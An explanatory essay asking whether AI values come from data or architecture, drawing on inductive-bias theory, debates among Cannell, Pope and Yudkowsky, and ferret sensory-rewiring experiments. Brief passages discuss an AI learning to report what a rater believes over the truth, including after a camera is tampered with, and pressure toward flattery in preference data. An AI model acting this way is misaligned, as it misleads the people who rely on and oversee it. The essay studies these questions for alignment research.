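# What the limits of brain plasticity show about whether AI values come from data or from architecture

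## Inductive bias, training data and the parts of a learning system

Brain plasticity is the ability of a nervous system to change its connections, and with them its abilities, in response to experience or injury. Neuroscientists have tested its limits for decades, partly by sending signals from one sense into tissue that normally serves another. Some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, cite such experiments to argue that an AI system's values come mainly from its training data and hardly at all from its design. Judging that argument requires some machine learning theory, a rough map of the brain's sensory pathways, and an outline of how developers train language models.

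### The parts of a learning system

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and training adjusts these weights. In brains, neurons loosely correspond to the units, and synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another, loosely correspond to the connections. Both kinds of system divide into five parts.

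| Part | In a brain | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: the fixed plan of the parts and their connections | The areas of the cortex and the nerve tracts between them | The number of layers, and the rule by which each word can draw on earlier words |
| Starting weights: connection strengths before learning | The strengths of synapses at birth | Random numbers, before any training |
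| Learning rule: the procedure that changes connections | A synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it fire close together | Gradient descent, which moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces error |
| Training signal: what counts as better | A burst of dopamine after an unexpected reward | The error in predicting the next word, or a score for a whole answer |
| Data | What an infant sees, hears and touches | Trillions of words of text, and people's rankings of answers |

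Engineers choose everything in the right-hand column and can write it down exactly. The brain column is less certain. Artificial networks rely on back-propagation, an algorithm that calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error, and *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* treats it as an open question how a brain could do the same. The brain's training signal is also uncertain. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesize in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* that the brain reduces many different kinds of error, which vary from region to region and over development. The parts of the learning system are also not neatly separate in the brain. Experience adds and prunes synapses as well as strengthening them, so some of an adult brain's wiring plan is a product of data.

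The best-mapped part of that plan runs from the sense organs to the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Signals from the eye leave the retina along the optic nerve, and most of the fibres end in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station in the thalamus. The thalamus is a paired structure deep in the brain through which nearly all sensory signals except smell travel. Neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus send fibres to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. Hearing takes more steps. The cochlea, in the inner ear, turns vibration into nerve impulses, which pass through several clusters of neurons in the brainstem and midbrain before they reach a different relay in the thalamus, the medial geniculate nucleus. This feeds the primary auditory cortex, or A1, in the temporal lobe at the side of the head. Both areas preserve the order of their inputs, so neighbouring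 points on the retina map to neighbouring points in V1, and neighbouring pitches map to neighbouring points in A1.

A language model gets its abilities in two phases, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and gradient descent adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe this process for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and then, in a shorter stage, on long documents. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is unreliable as an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in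 which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Developers then collect people's rankings of alternative answers. In the classic method, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. A newer method trains the language model directly on the rankings. For the larger Olmo model, pretraining took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

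Some developers also write down the values they are aiming for. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller of two Swiss open models toward a published charter in a final stage. Anthropic writes in its *Transparency Hub* (2026) that it post-trains its Claude models toward the values in a document it calls a constitution.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) pose a puzzle in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. A learner has to guess a function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. It sees that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict what 0 maps to.

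Most people would say 0, using the rule f(x) = x. But the rule f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic that wraps around at 19 as a clock wraps around at 12, also fits the three cases, because the product is zero at 4, 8 and 11. This rule sends 0 to 9. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and exactly one nineteenth of them give any particular answer for 0. The three cases therefore provide no reason to pick one answer over another, so whatever makes the learner pick f(x) = x has to come from outside them.

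Inductive bias is any basis for choosing one generalisation over another apart from "strict consistency with the instances", according to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, which Gordon and Desjardins quote in their 1995 survey. The term has since broadened. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists the training data among the things that determine a model's inductive bias, but the narrower sense is more useful here because it lets us ask whether data or bias matters more. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes it as a tie-breaker among models that all fit the data perfectly, and the tie-breaker can come from the architecture, the starting weights or the learning rule. The training signal, by contrast, determines what counts as fitting.

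The no-free-lunch theorems in mathematics turn the puzzle into a general claim. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate them with an example in which someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories. Any prediction method, sensible or perverse, makes no mistakes in one of these histories, one mistake in three of them, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over all eight, every method is right half the time.

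Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion that all learning methods are equally good. They object that the average gives every history equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. The objection is strong, because nobody has to make that assumption. It leaves intact the more modest claim that any procedure that goes from data alone to predictions has some bias built in and does well only in worlds that suit the bias.

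Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy version of evolution to argue that bias cannot come entirely from earlier data. Each creature computes one fixed function, and each day only the creatures that give the right output survive. After three days on the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors get those three right. But if the original population held every possible function in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on day four. Selection can strengthen an existing bias but cannot create one from a perfectly even start, so the first bias must be something that was not learned.

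Much of a learner's inductive bias, though not all of it, comes from earlier data. Evolution shaped the brain's wiring over millions of generations. A language model starts post-training with its pretrained weights, so pretraining text partly determines which solution it learns when several fit the post-training data equally well. Data and architecture are therefore hard to separate cleanly, and an answer about which one AI values come from has to specify the stage of learning.

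Experiments can separate the sources of bias. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared four common architectures on tasks such as learning a concept from five labelled examples. With random starting weights, average accuracy after 200 training steps was between 64% and 73%, depending on the architecture and input format. They then used meta-learning, which trains on many related tasks to find starting weights (and step sizes) that let a network learn a new task of the same kind quickly. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 86% after a single training step, and most of the difference between architectures disappeared. They also cite earlier work in which a network with meta-learned starting weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with ordinary starting weights needed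 about 20,000. But all four architectures failed badly on problems very different from those used in meta-learning.

Architecture still matters, and sometimes very small changes to it have an effect. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed only the activation functions of small language models. These are the curves that determine how strongly a unit responds to its input. They described the new curves with 128 numbers, tuned those numbers on one kind of text, then froze them and trained new models with the resulting curves. Curves tuned on mathematical text made models worse than standard ones at ordinary language, while curves tuned on ordinary language transferred fairly well to mathematics. The models had at most 120 million parameters, and it is unknown whether the effect persists in large ones.

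In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence. Networks that started with identical weights but used different learning rules developed different internal representations, and the network trained with one rule, Shampoo, retained more of what it had learned from the earlier versions.

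### The truth or the rater's opinion

The case that matters for alignment has the same form as the number puzzle. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond and answers questions about whether the diamond is still there. People train it on situations simple enough for them to know the answer. The system might learn to report what is really happening, or it might learn to report what a person watching the camera would believe. These answers differ once a thief has tampered with the camera. If the people made no mistakes in training, both ways of answering have exactly the same training error.

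Some invented numbers show what data can and cannot do here. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 answers that a human rater has marked good or bad, and suppose that in every case the true answer is also the one the rater likes. Two rules fit: "say what is true" (the truth rule) and "say what the rater believes" (the rater rule). Let the learner's bias favour the rater rule by 4 to 1. Bayes' theorem gives the way to update such odds:

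new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation under one rule ÷ its probability under the other)

Each of the 1,000 marks is equally probable under both rules, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 in favor of the rater rule. A million more answers of the same sort wouldn't change them.

The example can be extended with ten answers on which the rules disagree because the rater holds a common misconception. Someone who has checked the facts marks these answers, with a little noise, so that each mark agrees with the rule behind it nine times in ten. If all ten marks favour the true answer, each is nine times as likely under the truth rule as under the rater rule (0.9 against 0.1), and together they shift the odds by a factor of 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion. Odds of 4 to 1 for the rater rule become roughly 870 million to 1 for the truth rule. Even a learner that began with a bias of a million to one toward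 the rater rule would favour the truth rule after seven such answers.

So bias decides between the rules when they fit the data equally well, but a handful of the right examples can outweigh it when they don't. This requires somebody who has checked the facts to mark the ten answers. If the rater marks them according to the misconception instead, the same factor of 3.5 billion favours the rater rule. Christiano and colleagues make the general point that any error by the human labeller favours the system that copies the human. On questions that no human can check, nobody can supply the ten corrective marks.

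Real networks do not calculate explicit odds for a few simple rules. A network might memorise ten unusual cases as exceptions, or follow one rule on medical questions and the other on politics. Real ratings are also messier than the invented ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human preferences between AI answers and finds that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating of the user on average. There were many ties, and the results differed between collections. The widest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Data like these contain some pressure toward flattery, but much of the data fits either rule.

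### Two questions about a learner

The example separates two questions that are easy to confuse. The learnability question is whether a system can learn something at all, and how much data and time it needs. The generalisation question is which solution the system learns when several fit the training data equally well. In the rater example, the network could learn either rule from suitable data, but that does not answer the generalisation question.

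A system can be both very flexible and strongly biased. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) distinguishes restriction biases, which rule out some solutions, from soft biases, which leave every solution available but favor some over others. *Neural Redshift* (2024) makes the same point about the simplest kind of neural network, which can in principle learn any function but is strongly biased toward some of them. So the fact that a system could learn almost anything is only weak evidence that its design doesn't influence what it does learn.

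"Learn" can mean representing something, performing it or valuing it, and a system can represent a fact but fail to use it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six base models and their post-trained versions on whether statements, including negated ones, were true. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off a network's internal activity, recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers. The models also represented the information needed to tell human from AI authorship in German texts, but post-training made their answers on that task worse on average.

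A value, in a person, an animal or a model, is a stable tendency to favour some outcomes over others across situations. Knowledge and ability don't imply such a tendency. A pharmacist can recognise and measure out a lethal dose without wanting anyone to swallow it. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 5.5 show how ability and inclination can differ in a language model. It answered more factual questions correctly than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but stuck to what it believed less often in a test of honesty under pressure. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, however, it did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of eight kinds of misleading behaviour. A single test of honesty can't establish whether a model values honesty, because a value has to hold across situations.

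## How brain plasticity became an argument about AI values

### From a uniform cortex to a single algorithm

In the 1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle recorded from the touch area of the cat's cortex and found that neurons stacked on top of one another tend to respond to the same kind of stimulus. He called such a stack a column. In 1978 he proposed that columns do the same kind of processing everywhere in the cortex, so that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex". On this view an area is visual or motor because of what it connects to. *The life of the cortical column* recounts part of the evidence, which was that anatomists had found about 110 neurons in a small cylinder of tissue, whichever area they took it from.

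Mountcastle's claim was narrower than it later sounded. He adds, in the passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, that the idea has nothing to do with equipotentiality, the psychologist Karl Lashley's notion that one part of the cortex can stand in for another. Two areas can do the same sort of processing without being interchangeable.

*The life of the cortical column* reports that most neuroscientists today would dispute Mountcastle's idea that the cortex consists of uniform vertical bands. His own group, recording from awake monkeys, kept finding cells that did not match their columns, and a new staining method then revealed a previously unknown pattern of patches in the visual cortex. *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure of the World* (2017) builds on his hypothesis but calls it controversial, partly because nobody has worked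 out what function a column performs. Even if the column is not the right unit, the looser idea that all of the cortex learns in roughly the same way could still be true.

The computer engineer Jeff Hawkins brought that looser idea to a wide audience in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. He wrote of a common "algorithm", which Information Philosopher points out was his word, not Mountcastle's. He also added evidence of plasticity to the anatomical evidence. Surgeons had connected the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound, and the animals could see with it. Pieces of rat visual cortex, moved at around birth into a region for touch, came to process touch. Literate people have a patch of cortex devoted to letters, although writing is too recent for evolution to have prepared one. A blind climber, Erik Weihenmayer, wore a device that turned a camera's picture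 into points of pressure on his tongue, and could make out a ball rolling toward him and reach for a drink.

Hawkins concluded that engineers could give a machine running the cortical algorithm any senses they liked, including radar and sonar. He still attributed a large role to genes, because they determine which regions connect to which. His argument was about perception and intelligence, not about what goals such a machine would have.

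By 2012, AI researchers had a name for the idea, the "single algorithm hypothesis". Dean, Corrado and Shlens, who worked at Google, accepted it with reservations in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (2012). They noted that the rewired ferrets' new visual maps were less orderly than normal ones. They also thought the hypothesis might hold only for primary sensory areas such as V1 and A1, and that language and planning might need something else.

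The same authors also accepted, again with reservations, that the mind consists largely of specialised modules. They took seriously evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby's proposal that evolution has built in responses to things like reciprocity, social dominance and incest. A brain could therefore run one algorithm throughout its cortex and still have innate social drives. Anyone who argues that values are learned because the cortex is uniform has to rule out that possibility.

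### Cannell's universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell's 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* presented two hypotheses about the mind as rivals. Evolved modularity, which Cannell attributed to Cosmides and Tooby, holds that most mental machinery is innate and learning fills in details. The universal learning hypothesis holds that people learn every significant mental algorithm, and that only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small set of simple circuits are innate.

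Cannell defines a universal learning machine as one that starts with a prior (a starting preference among the models it might learn), an initial utility function that scores outcomes, and a learning algorithm. He expects the prior to be tiny compared with what the machine later learns. The human primary visual cortex alone has around 200 million neurons, and the genome is too small to list their connections. It can only specify a repeating pattern, and experience determines the rest.

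Cannell's experimental evidence was the rewired ferrets, the tongue display, and blind people who navigate by clicking and listening for echoes, which they process largely in what would otherwise be visual cortex. He also cited the recent success of deep learning, in which fairly simple networks with general-purpose learning rules had come to dominate image recognition, speech recognition and Atari games. From this he concluded that data "is all that matters" in the end, and that 99.999% of the adult mind, measured as information, is a product of culture. On this view, the way to get a benevolent AI is to raise it well. He suggested educating AI systems in simulated worlds, starting with low-tech ones, without letting them know that the worlds were simulated.

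The essay makes a weaker claim about values than its slogan suggests. Cannell says that the brain has to start with some initial value function. Infants, for instance, are born with taste detectors and simple likes and dislikes, which experience then refines, so that adults come to enjoy coffee and beer. His machine likewise starts with three things that don't come from its data, and one of them is a set of values. When a reader asked whether the hypothesis meant that childhood experiences shape personality, Cannell preferred to say that they shape the mind, because "personality" suggested more innate traits to him. He thought some people are probably born with a stronger drive to learn.

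Cannell also argued that finding something brains cannot learn in practice would not refute his hypothesis, because the obstacle might be quantitative. An old Intel 486 chip, for example, is a general-purpose computer even though it may fail to finish a calculation within a human lifetime. This is a fair point about what is possible in principle, but it protects the hypothesis from nearly every failure that a neuroscientist could observe. It also does little for AI developers, who face the limits on data and time that the comparison sets aside.

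Readers of the essay raised several objections. Cortical areas sit in much the same places from one person to the next, and even across species, which is odd if any patch could do any job. Damage to particular areas causes particular disabilities, such as an inability to recognise faces, and recovery is often incomplete. Many mammals can do complicated things within hours of birth. One reader added that the animals and people in the plasticity studies still had their ordinary specialised regions, so their brains may have learned to send the unusual signals there.

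Cannell answered most of these objections. He said electrodes and brain scans had shown activity in the repurposed tissue itself. He argued that brain damage would destroy a learned skill as surely as an innate one, so it could not be used to distinguish the hypotheses, and that stroke patients relearn a good deal. He attributed much of the consistent map to location, saying that the visual area becomes visual because it is closest to the visual input.

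The point about damage is sound, but it does not explain why another region so often fails to take over afterwards. The geographical reply is weaker. The primary visual cortex is about as far from the eyes as any part of the cortex, so "closest" has to mean closest along the wiring. That wiring is part of the architecture, and if it determines which data reach which tissue, architecture has shaped the outcome even where all the tissue learns in the same way.

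### Yudkowsky and Pope on the space of minds

In early 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, said on the podcast *Bankless* that the space of possible minds is very wide. He asked listeners to picture a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. He compared people to cars of the same make and model, with the same brand of engine, that differ only in their paint. If he is right, people from very different cultures have similar minds because they share a brain design, and an AI with a different design could have a very different mind even after reading everything that people have written.

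Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in machine learning, replied that March in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023). He brought in plasticity while answering a different remark, that human minds are not fully general because evolution fitted them for throwing and running better than for programming. Pope pointed out that engineers had designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for language, and that almost the same design turned out to learn images, audio and games. He added that sensory substitution works and that the brain of someone who loses a sense reuses the idle regions, which suggests that "we're not that constrained by our architecture". This claim addresses the learnability question, and Pope did not present it as evidence about values.

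Pope's case about values rests on other arguments, and in the main one he disputes the sphere. He expects the minds that people could actually build to cluster on thin strands of the available space, as real data with many dimensions nearly always do. In one experiment that he cites, researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40. In another, researchers joined parts of separately trained networks and the combination worked. He adds that developers have few sources of training data, nearly all of it human writing, which should make AI minds more like human ones. He also argues that differences between minds will come more from their data than from their learning processes, because learning processes are much simpler.

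The experiments support part of this, showing that networks vary little when the data and the architecture are both roughly fixed. But because both are fixed, the experiments cannot show which one keeps the variation small. The argument from simplicity is also incomplete, because a short instruction can have large effects. For example, reversing the sign of the score in reinforcement learning changes one character of the code, but the network then learns to seek what it would have learned to avoid.

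Pope went further that June in an interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that inductive biases themselves come to a very great extent from data. He described a small network that researchers had trained to distinguish points inside a circle from points outside it. After training, most small changes to its weights changed the radius of the whole circle. If the network were then trained to classify a new point just beyond the edge as inside, it would therefore tend to enlarge the circle rather than add a bump for that one point. Its earlier data had biased how it learned from later data. Pope expects the same in brains, though he said researchers would need better tools to check.

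He then offered two observations that he took as signs that human values are robust. The first was that blind people have much the same morals as sighted people, even though their sensory data is very different and evolution can hardly have adapted humans to blindness. The second was that people who have had only one brain hemisphere since soon after birth behave almost like everyone else.

He gave no measurements of either group's values. If he is right, blind people have the same values as everyone else despite having different data, which is hard to explain if values follow data. People with one hemisphere also have the same values, despite their different architecture, and this fits that view better. Both groups, like everyone else, have human reward circuits and grow up among people who talk to them, praise them and scold them. We cannot tell from these observations which of these two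 things keeps their values the same.

Pope accepts that genes matter. He told his interviewer that the brain's layout, the noise in its neurons and an infant's tendency to look at faces probably all affect a person's values, and that his first guess for any behavioural trait would be half genes and half environment. In his account, genes work mostly by setting what a person finds rewarding, and values then form through experience. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about how different from people an AI system would end up if it had a different design but was trained on human data, not about whether humans are blank slates.

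### Whether one training record allows many goals

The dispute came up again in 2025 around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book suggests that a powerful AI's preferences might be so chaotic that training it twice would give two different results. A summary of the book's case illustrated this with a picture of AI systems of many different shapes all passing the same test, most of them nothing like what their makers had in mind. One critic in the online discussion, who also thinks that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, objected to the picture.

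The critic objected that counting the possibilities does little to predict which one training will find. Many settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour, and a simple behaviour has far more such settings than a complicated one, so gradient descent is much more likely to find a simple one. The evidence also suggests that training is fairly regular. Researchers have found paths of low error that join the results of separate training runs, and different models trained on different data often develop compatible internal representations. The critic asked why companies succeed in training assistants that mostly do as they are told, even when another AI system supplies the ratings, if the results are as unpredictable as the drawing implies.

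The book's defenders granted that the bias toward simplicity exists, but said it does not guarantee safety, because developers do not know which data would make the intended goals the simplest ones that fit. They said it is up to developers to show that they do know. The critic agreed that nobody knows how to do this for a superintelligent system, and worried that the risk would grow as more of the training came from rewards and less from human text. But the critic thought the main danger was that developers would reward the wrong thing and get it, while the defenders thought that even a well-chosen set of examples might not produce the intended goals.

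The truth rule and the rater rule from the earlier example are both short, so a bias toward simple rules will eliminate thousands of contorted alternatives but isn't enough to determine which of the two a learner adopts.

In a separate exchange about how networks recognise images, one participant suggested that a result had more to do with data than with the network's design. Another replied that asking which matters "more" is confused, because learning needs both data and bias, and a system can learn practically anything if either one is varied while the other is held fixed. That participant added that people and AI systems might share 99% of their biases, but that this would not be very reassuring. The shared part would be the preference for simplicity that any successful learner needs, which does not produce good values by itself.

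The reply is right about learning in general, but comparing the effects of data and architecture can make sense within a stated range of each. In an invented example, a developer trains two architectures on each of two data sets and scores the four models for honesty. The architectures score 60 and 62 on the first data set, and 85 and 88 on the second. Changing the data moves the score by about 25 points and changing the architecture moves it by two or three, so data matters more among these four models. Architecture could have mattered more if the data sets had been nearly identical, or if one architecture had been too weak to learn from either.

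### The argument in five steps

No single writer sets out the whole argument from plasticity to AI values. Hawkins argues only about intelligence, and Pope uses plasticity only to argue about generality. Their contributions and Cannell's together form an argument with three premises and two inferences, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Cortex can learn to handle any input. The tests are experiments that reroute a sense, remove it, distort it or delay it, along with brain–computer interfaces, which reveal which patterns of activity an animal can learn to produce. It isn't enough for neurons to respond to the new signal. Researchers have to measure how well the animal or person performs, compare that with normal performance, and look as hard for failures as for successes.

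2. Therefore architecture constrains a learner very little. This follows only if the failures are few and if the inputs were really unlike the ones that the tissue normally receives. Sight and hearing both reach the cortex as orderly maps, so swapping them is a gentler test than it looks. A harsher one would destroy the order. It also matters whether rewired tissue reaches the same solution as normal tissue, or carries traces of its original wiring into the new task.

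3. Artificial networks resemble cortex in this respect. Experimenters can shuffle the pixels of every image, or attach random labels, and see what networks of different designs still learn. The amount of data that each design then needs, and how it handles new cases, are as informative as whether it succeeds.

4. Brains learn values in the same way as they learn to perceive. Rewired ferrets cannot test this, because seeing with unusual tissue is not a preference. The relevant evidence concerns what animals want before they have had any chance to learn it, how far people's values run in families for genetic reasons, and what the reward circuits contain at birth, a subject on which the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Steven Byrnes and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller have taken different positions.

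5. Therefore an AI system's values follow its data. Here researchers can skip the brain and experiment on language models directly. They can train one network on different data, and then train different networks on the same data, changing the architecture, the starting weights or the learning rule one at a time. The measurements should include situations that the training data left open, and enough of them to tell a value from a habit.

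## Rerouted input: one sense wired into another sense's cortex

The rewired ferrets that Hawkins and Cannell cited came from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which first reported them in 1988. The animals see with their hearing cortex, but less sharply than through the normal pathway. Neuroscientists disagree about how much the tissue had to change.

### How signals from the eye reach the hearing cortex

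A newborn ferret's brain is very immature, and its eyes stay shut for about a month. When the ferret is a day old, the fibres that will carry signals from the thalamus into the cortex still end just beneath the cortex, and the long sideways connections between cortical neurons haven't started to grow. An experimenter can therefore change the input before the cortex has organised itself much around the usual one.

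Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, operated at this age. They destroyed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where many fibres from the eye normally end, and cut off sound signals to the medial geniculate nucleus, the hearing relay in the thalamus. Some of the growing retinal fibres then extended into the relay, because they had lost one of their usual destinations and the relay had lost its usual input. The surgeons didn't join any nerves, and they left the connections from the relay to A1 alone, so signals from the eye reached A1 by the last leg of the route that sound normally takes.

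This input differs slightly from the input to V1. *Experimentally Induced Retinal Projections to the Ferret Auditory Thalamus* (Angelucci, Clasca and colleagues, 1997) reports that the retinal fibres form scattered clusters in the hearing relay, whereas in the normal visual relay the fibres from each eye form layers. Most of the rerouted fibres also seem to come from W cells, retinal cells that have slow fibres and often carry coarse spatial detail. V1 gets most of its input from X and Y cells.

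*The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* (Pallas, 2017) reports that in newborn hamsters and mice, damage similar to that used in ferrets also makes retinal fibres grow into other senses' relays, including the one for touch.

### How single cells respond

A visual neuron's receptive field is the part of the scene in which light can change its firing. Many neurons in V1 also have a preferred orientation. For example, a neuron might fire strongly when a vertical edge crosses its receptive field and weakly when a horizontal one does. In *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1992) looked for the same properties in the A1 of rewired ferrets.

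Cells in rewired A1 preferred particular orientations and directions of movement, to about the same degree as cells in normal V1. Some were simple cells, which respond to an edge only at a particular place in the receptive field, and others were complex cells, which respond to it anywhere in the field. The proportions of the two types were very similar to those in V1. But the receptive fields in A1 were larger, the responses to visual stimuli were weaker, and the cells took longer to respond when the experimenters stimulated their inputs electrically.

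The W cells, rather than the tissue, could account for some of these shortcomings. V1 might also do worse if it had to rely on the same slow, coarse input. The experiment changed both the tissue and the type of retinal cell feeding it, so we can't determine from it how much each contributed.

Sharma and colleagues measured the sharpness of orientation tuning with an index from 0 to 1. The index can be pictured using one arrow for each orientation of a striped pattern. The arrow's length is the cell's firing rate, and its angle is twice the angle of the stripes, because stripes look the same after a half turn. The index is the length of the arrows' sum divided by the sum of their lengths. Suppose a cell fires 12 times a second for vertical stripes, 4 times for each diagonal and not at all for horizontal ones. The two diagonal arrows point in opposite directions and cancel, so the arrows' sum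 has length 12. Dividing that by the total length of 20 gives an index of 0.6. A cell that fires equally for every orientation scores 0.

On this index, the 42 cells they recorded in rewired A1 were statistically indistinguishable from 48 cells in normal V1, as were 31 cells in the anterior auditory field, a neighbouring hearing area that gets some of its input from A1. Average firing rates were also close, at 13.7 spikes a second in rewired A1 and 14.2 in V1, which seems to conflict with the weaker responses that Roe and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the later recordings came only from the upper layers of the cortex, in regions where imaging had already shown visual activity.

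### Orientation maps and sideways connections

In V1, neurons that prefer the same orientation sit together in patches, and the preferred orientation changes gradually from one patch to the next. All the orientations meet at points called pinwheels, like slices of a pie. Sharma and colleagues mapped this arrangement by showing moving stripes to ferrets and filming the exposed cortex, which reflects slightly less light where it is active.

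All four of the rewired ferrets the researchers imaged had an orientation map in A1. In two normal ferrets, A1 did not respond to the stripes. The rewired maps were stable over four or five hours of imaging, but they were less orderly than the V1 maps of three normal ferrets. Their patches were larger and recurred less regularly, and they had a quarter as many pinwheels for the same area. The groups were small, but the difference in pinwheel density between them was much larger than the variation within either group.

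The team then injected a tracer at single spots in the cortex. Nerve endings absorb the tracer and carry it back to their cell bodies, so it shows which neurons connect to that spot. In normal A1, these neurons lie mostly in a band running from front to back, along a strip of cells that respond best to the same pitch. In rewired A1, they spread out from side to side instead, as they do in V1.

| Measure in Sharma and colleagues' ferrets | Normal V1 | Rewired A1 | Normal A1 |
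|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation tuning | Sharp | Equally sharp | No response to light |
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | No map |
| Patches of connected neurons around an injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Main direction of the connections | Side to side | Side to side | Front to back |
| Regularity of the connections' spacing | Highest | In between | Lowest |

As in V1, the connections in rewired A1 mostly linked patches that preferred similar orientations. So the new input changed how the cortex wired itself, even though the surgeons never touched it. But rewired A1 developed sharp tuning without the orderly map that accompanies it in V1, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that the two are independent.

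Sharma and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Other researchers had artificially stimulated the optic nerves of young ferrets, which scrambled the normal pattern of signals. Cells in V1 ended up poorly tuned, but the map looked normal. They caution that this stimulation began late in development and may have been too crude to disrupt the map. Still, the two experiments suggest that the tuning of single cells depends more on the input, and the layout of the map more on the tissue.

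### What happened to hearing

Visual input only partly took over A1. Pallas reports that many A1 neurons still responded to sound, but they needed louder sounds and were less selective for pitch. Some responded to both sound and light. These mixed cells took the place of cells that responded only to sound, and the more extensive the early damage, the more cells responded only to light.

The orderly map of pitch had almost disappeared. Pallas suggests that the two senses need incompatible maps, because pitch varies along one dimension and a picture has two. Some other brain areas successfully process sight and sound together, but in those areas both senses use a map of where things are. A1 normally has no map of where sounds come from, so the new map of visual space had no matching sound map to align with. A1's existing organisation did not prevent it from processing visual input, but may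 have made it harder to process sight and sound at once.

### Whether the ferrets see with A1

Cells that respond to light help an animal only if the rest of its brain can interpret their signals. To test whether it could, Sur's laboratory rewired one hemisphere in each of a group of ferrets and left the other normal. Each hemisphere receives signals mainly from the opposite half of the visual field. The experimenters trained the ferrets to respond one way to a sound and another way to a light shown to the normal hemisphere. They then showed lights to the rewired hemisphere.

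The ferrets responded to activity in A1 as they did to lights. If that activity always felt like sound, whatever caused it, they should have responded as they did to sounds.

The rewired hemisphere still had its ordinary visual pathway, so the ferret might have been using that to see. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes the lesions that tested this. Destroying the ordinary visual relay on the rewired side made no significant difference to how well the ferret detected lights. Destroying the rewired A1 left it largely unable to detect lights on that side, though it could still detect sounds. This is strong evidence that the ferret was using A1 to see, and it answers the objection from Cannell's readers that the brain might have sent the unusual signals to its ordinary visual areas.

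The laboratory also tested how sharp this vision was, using striped patterns of varying fineness. The ferrets could discriminate them through the rewired pathway, but the stripes had to be coarser than the finest ones the normal pathway can resolve.

### Orientation tuning before sight

In normal ferrets and cats, some V1 neurons prefer particular orientations before the animal has seen anything, so A1 may not have learned about edges by seeing them. Cats also develop matching orientation maps for the two eyes when experimenters keep one eyelid or the other closed at all times, so that the eyes never see at the same time. Results like these led some researchers to propose that the map relies on a built-in scaffold of connections.

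Early tuning doesn't rule out learning, because the retina produces its own signals. Pallas describes waves of spontaneous activity that sweep across it before the eyes open. Each wave makes neighbouring cells fire at about the same time, much as a moving edge would. A learning rule that strengthens connections between neurons that fire together can use this timing to identify which signals come from neighbouring parts of the retina. It could begin to form orientation-selective circuits in the same way.

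These waves are hard to classify as either data or architecture. The cortex receives them as input and can learn from them, but they carry no information about the outside world. The retina's own wiring generates them, so evolution has in effect supplied some of the training data.

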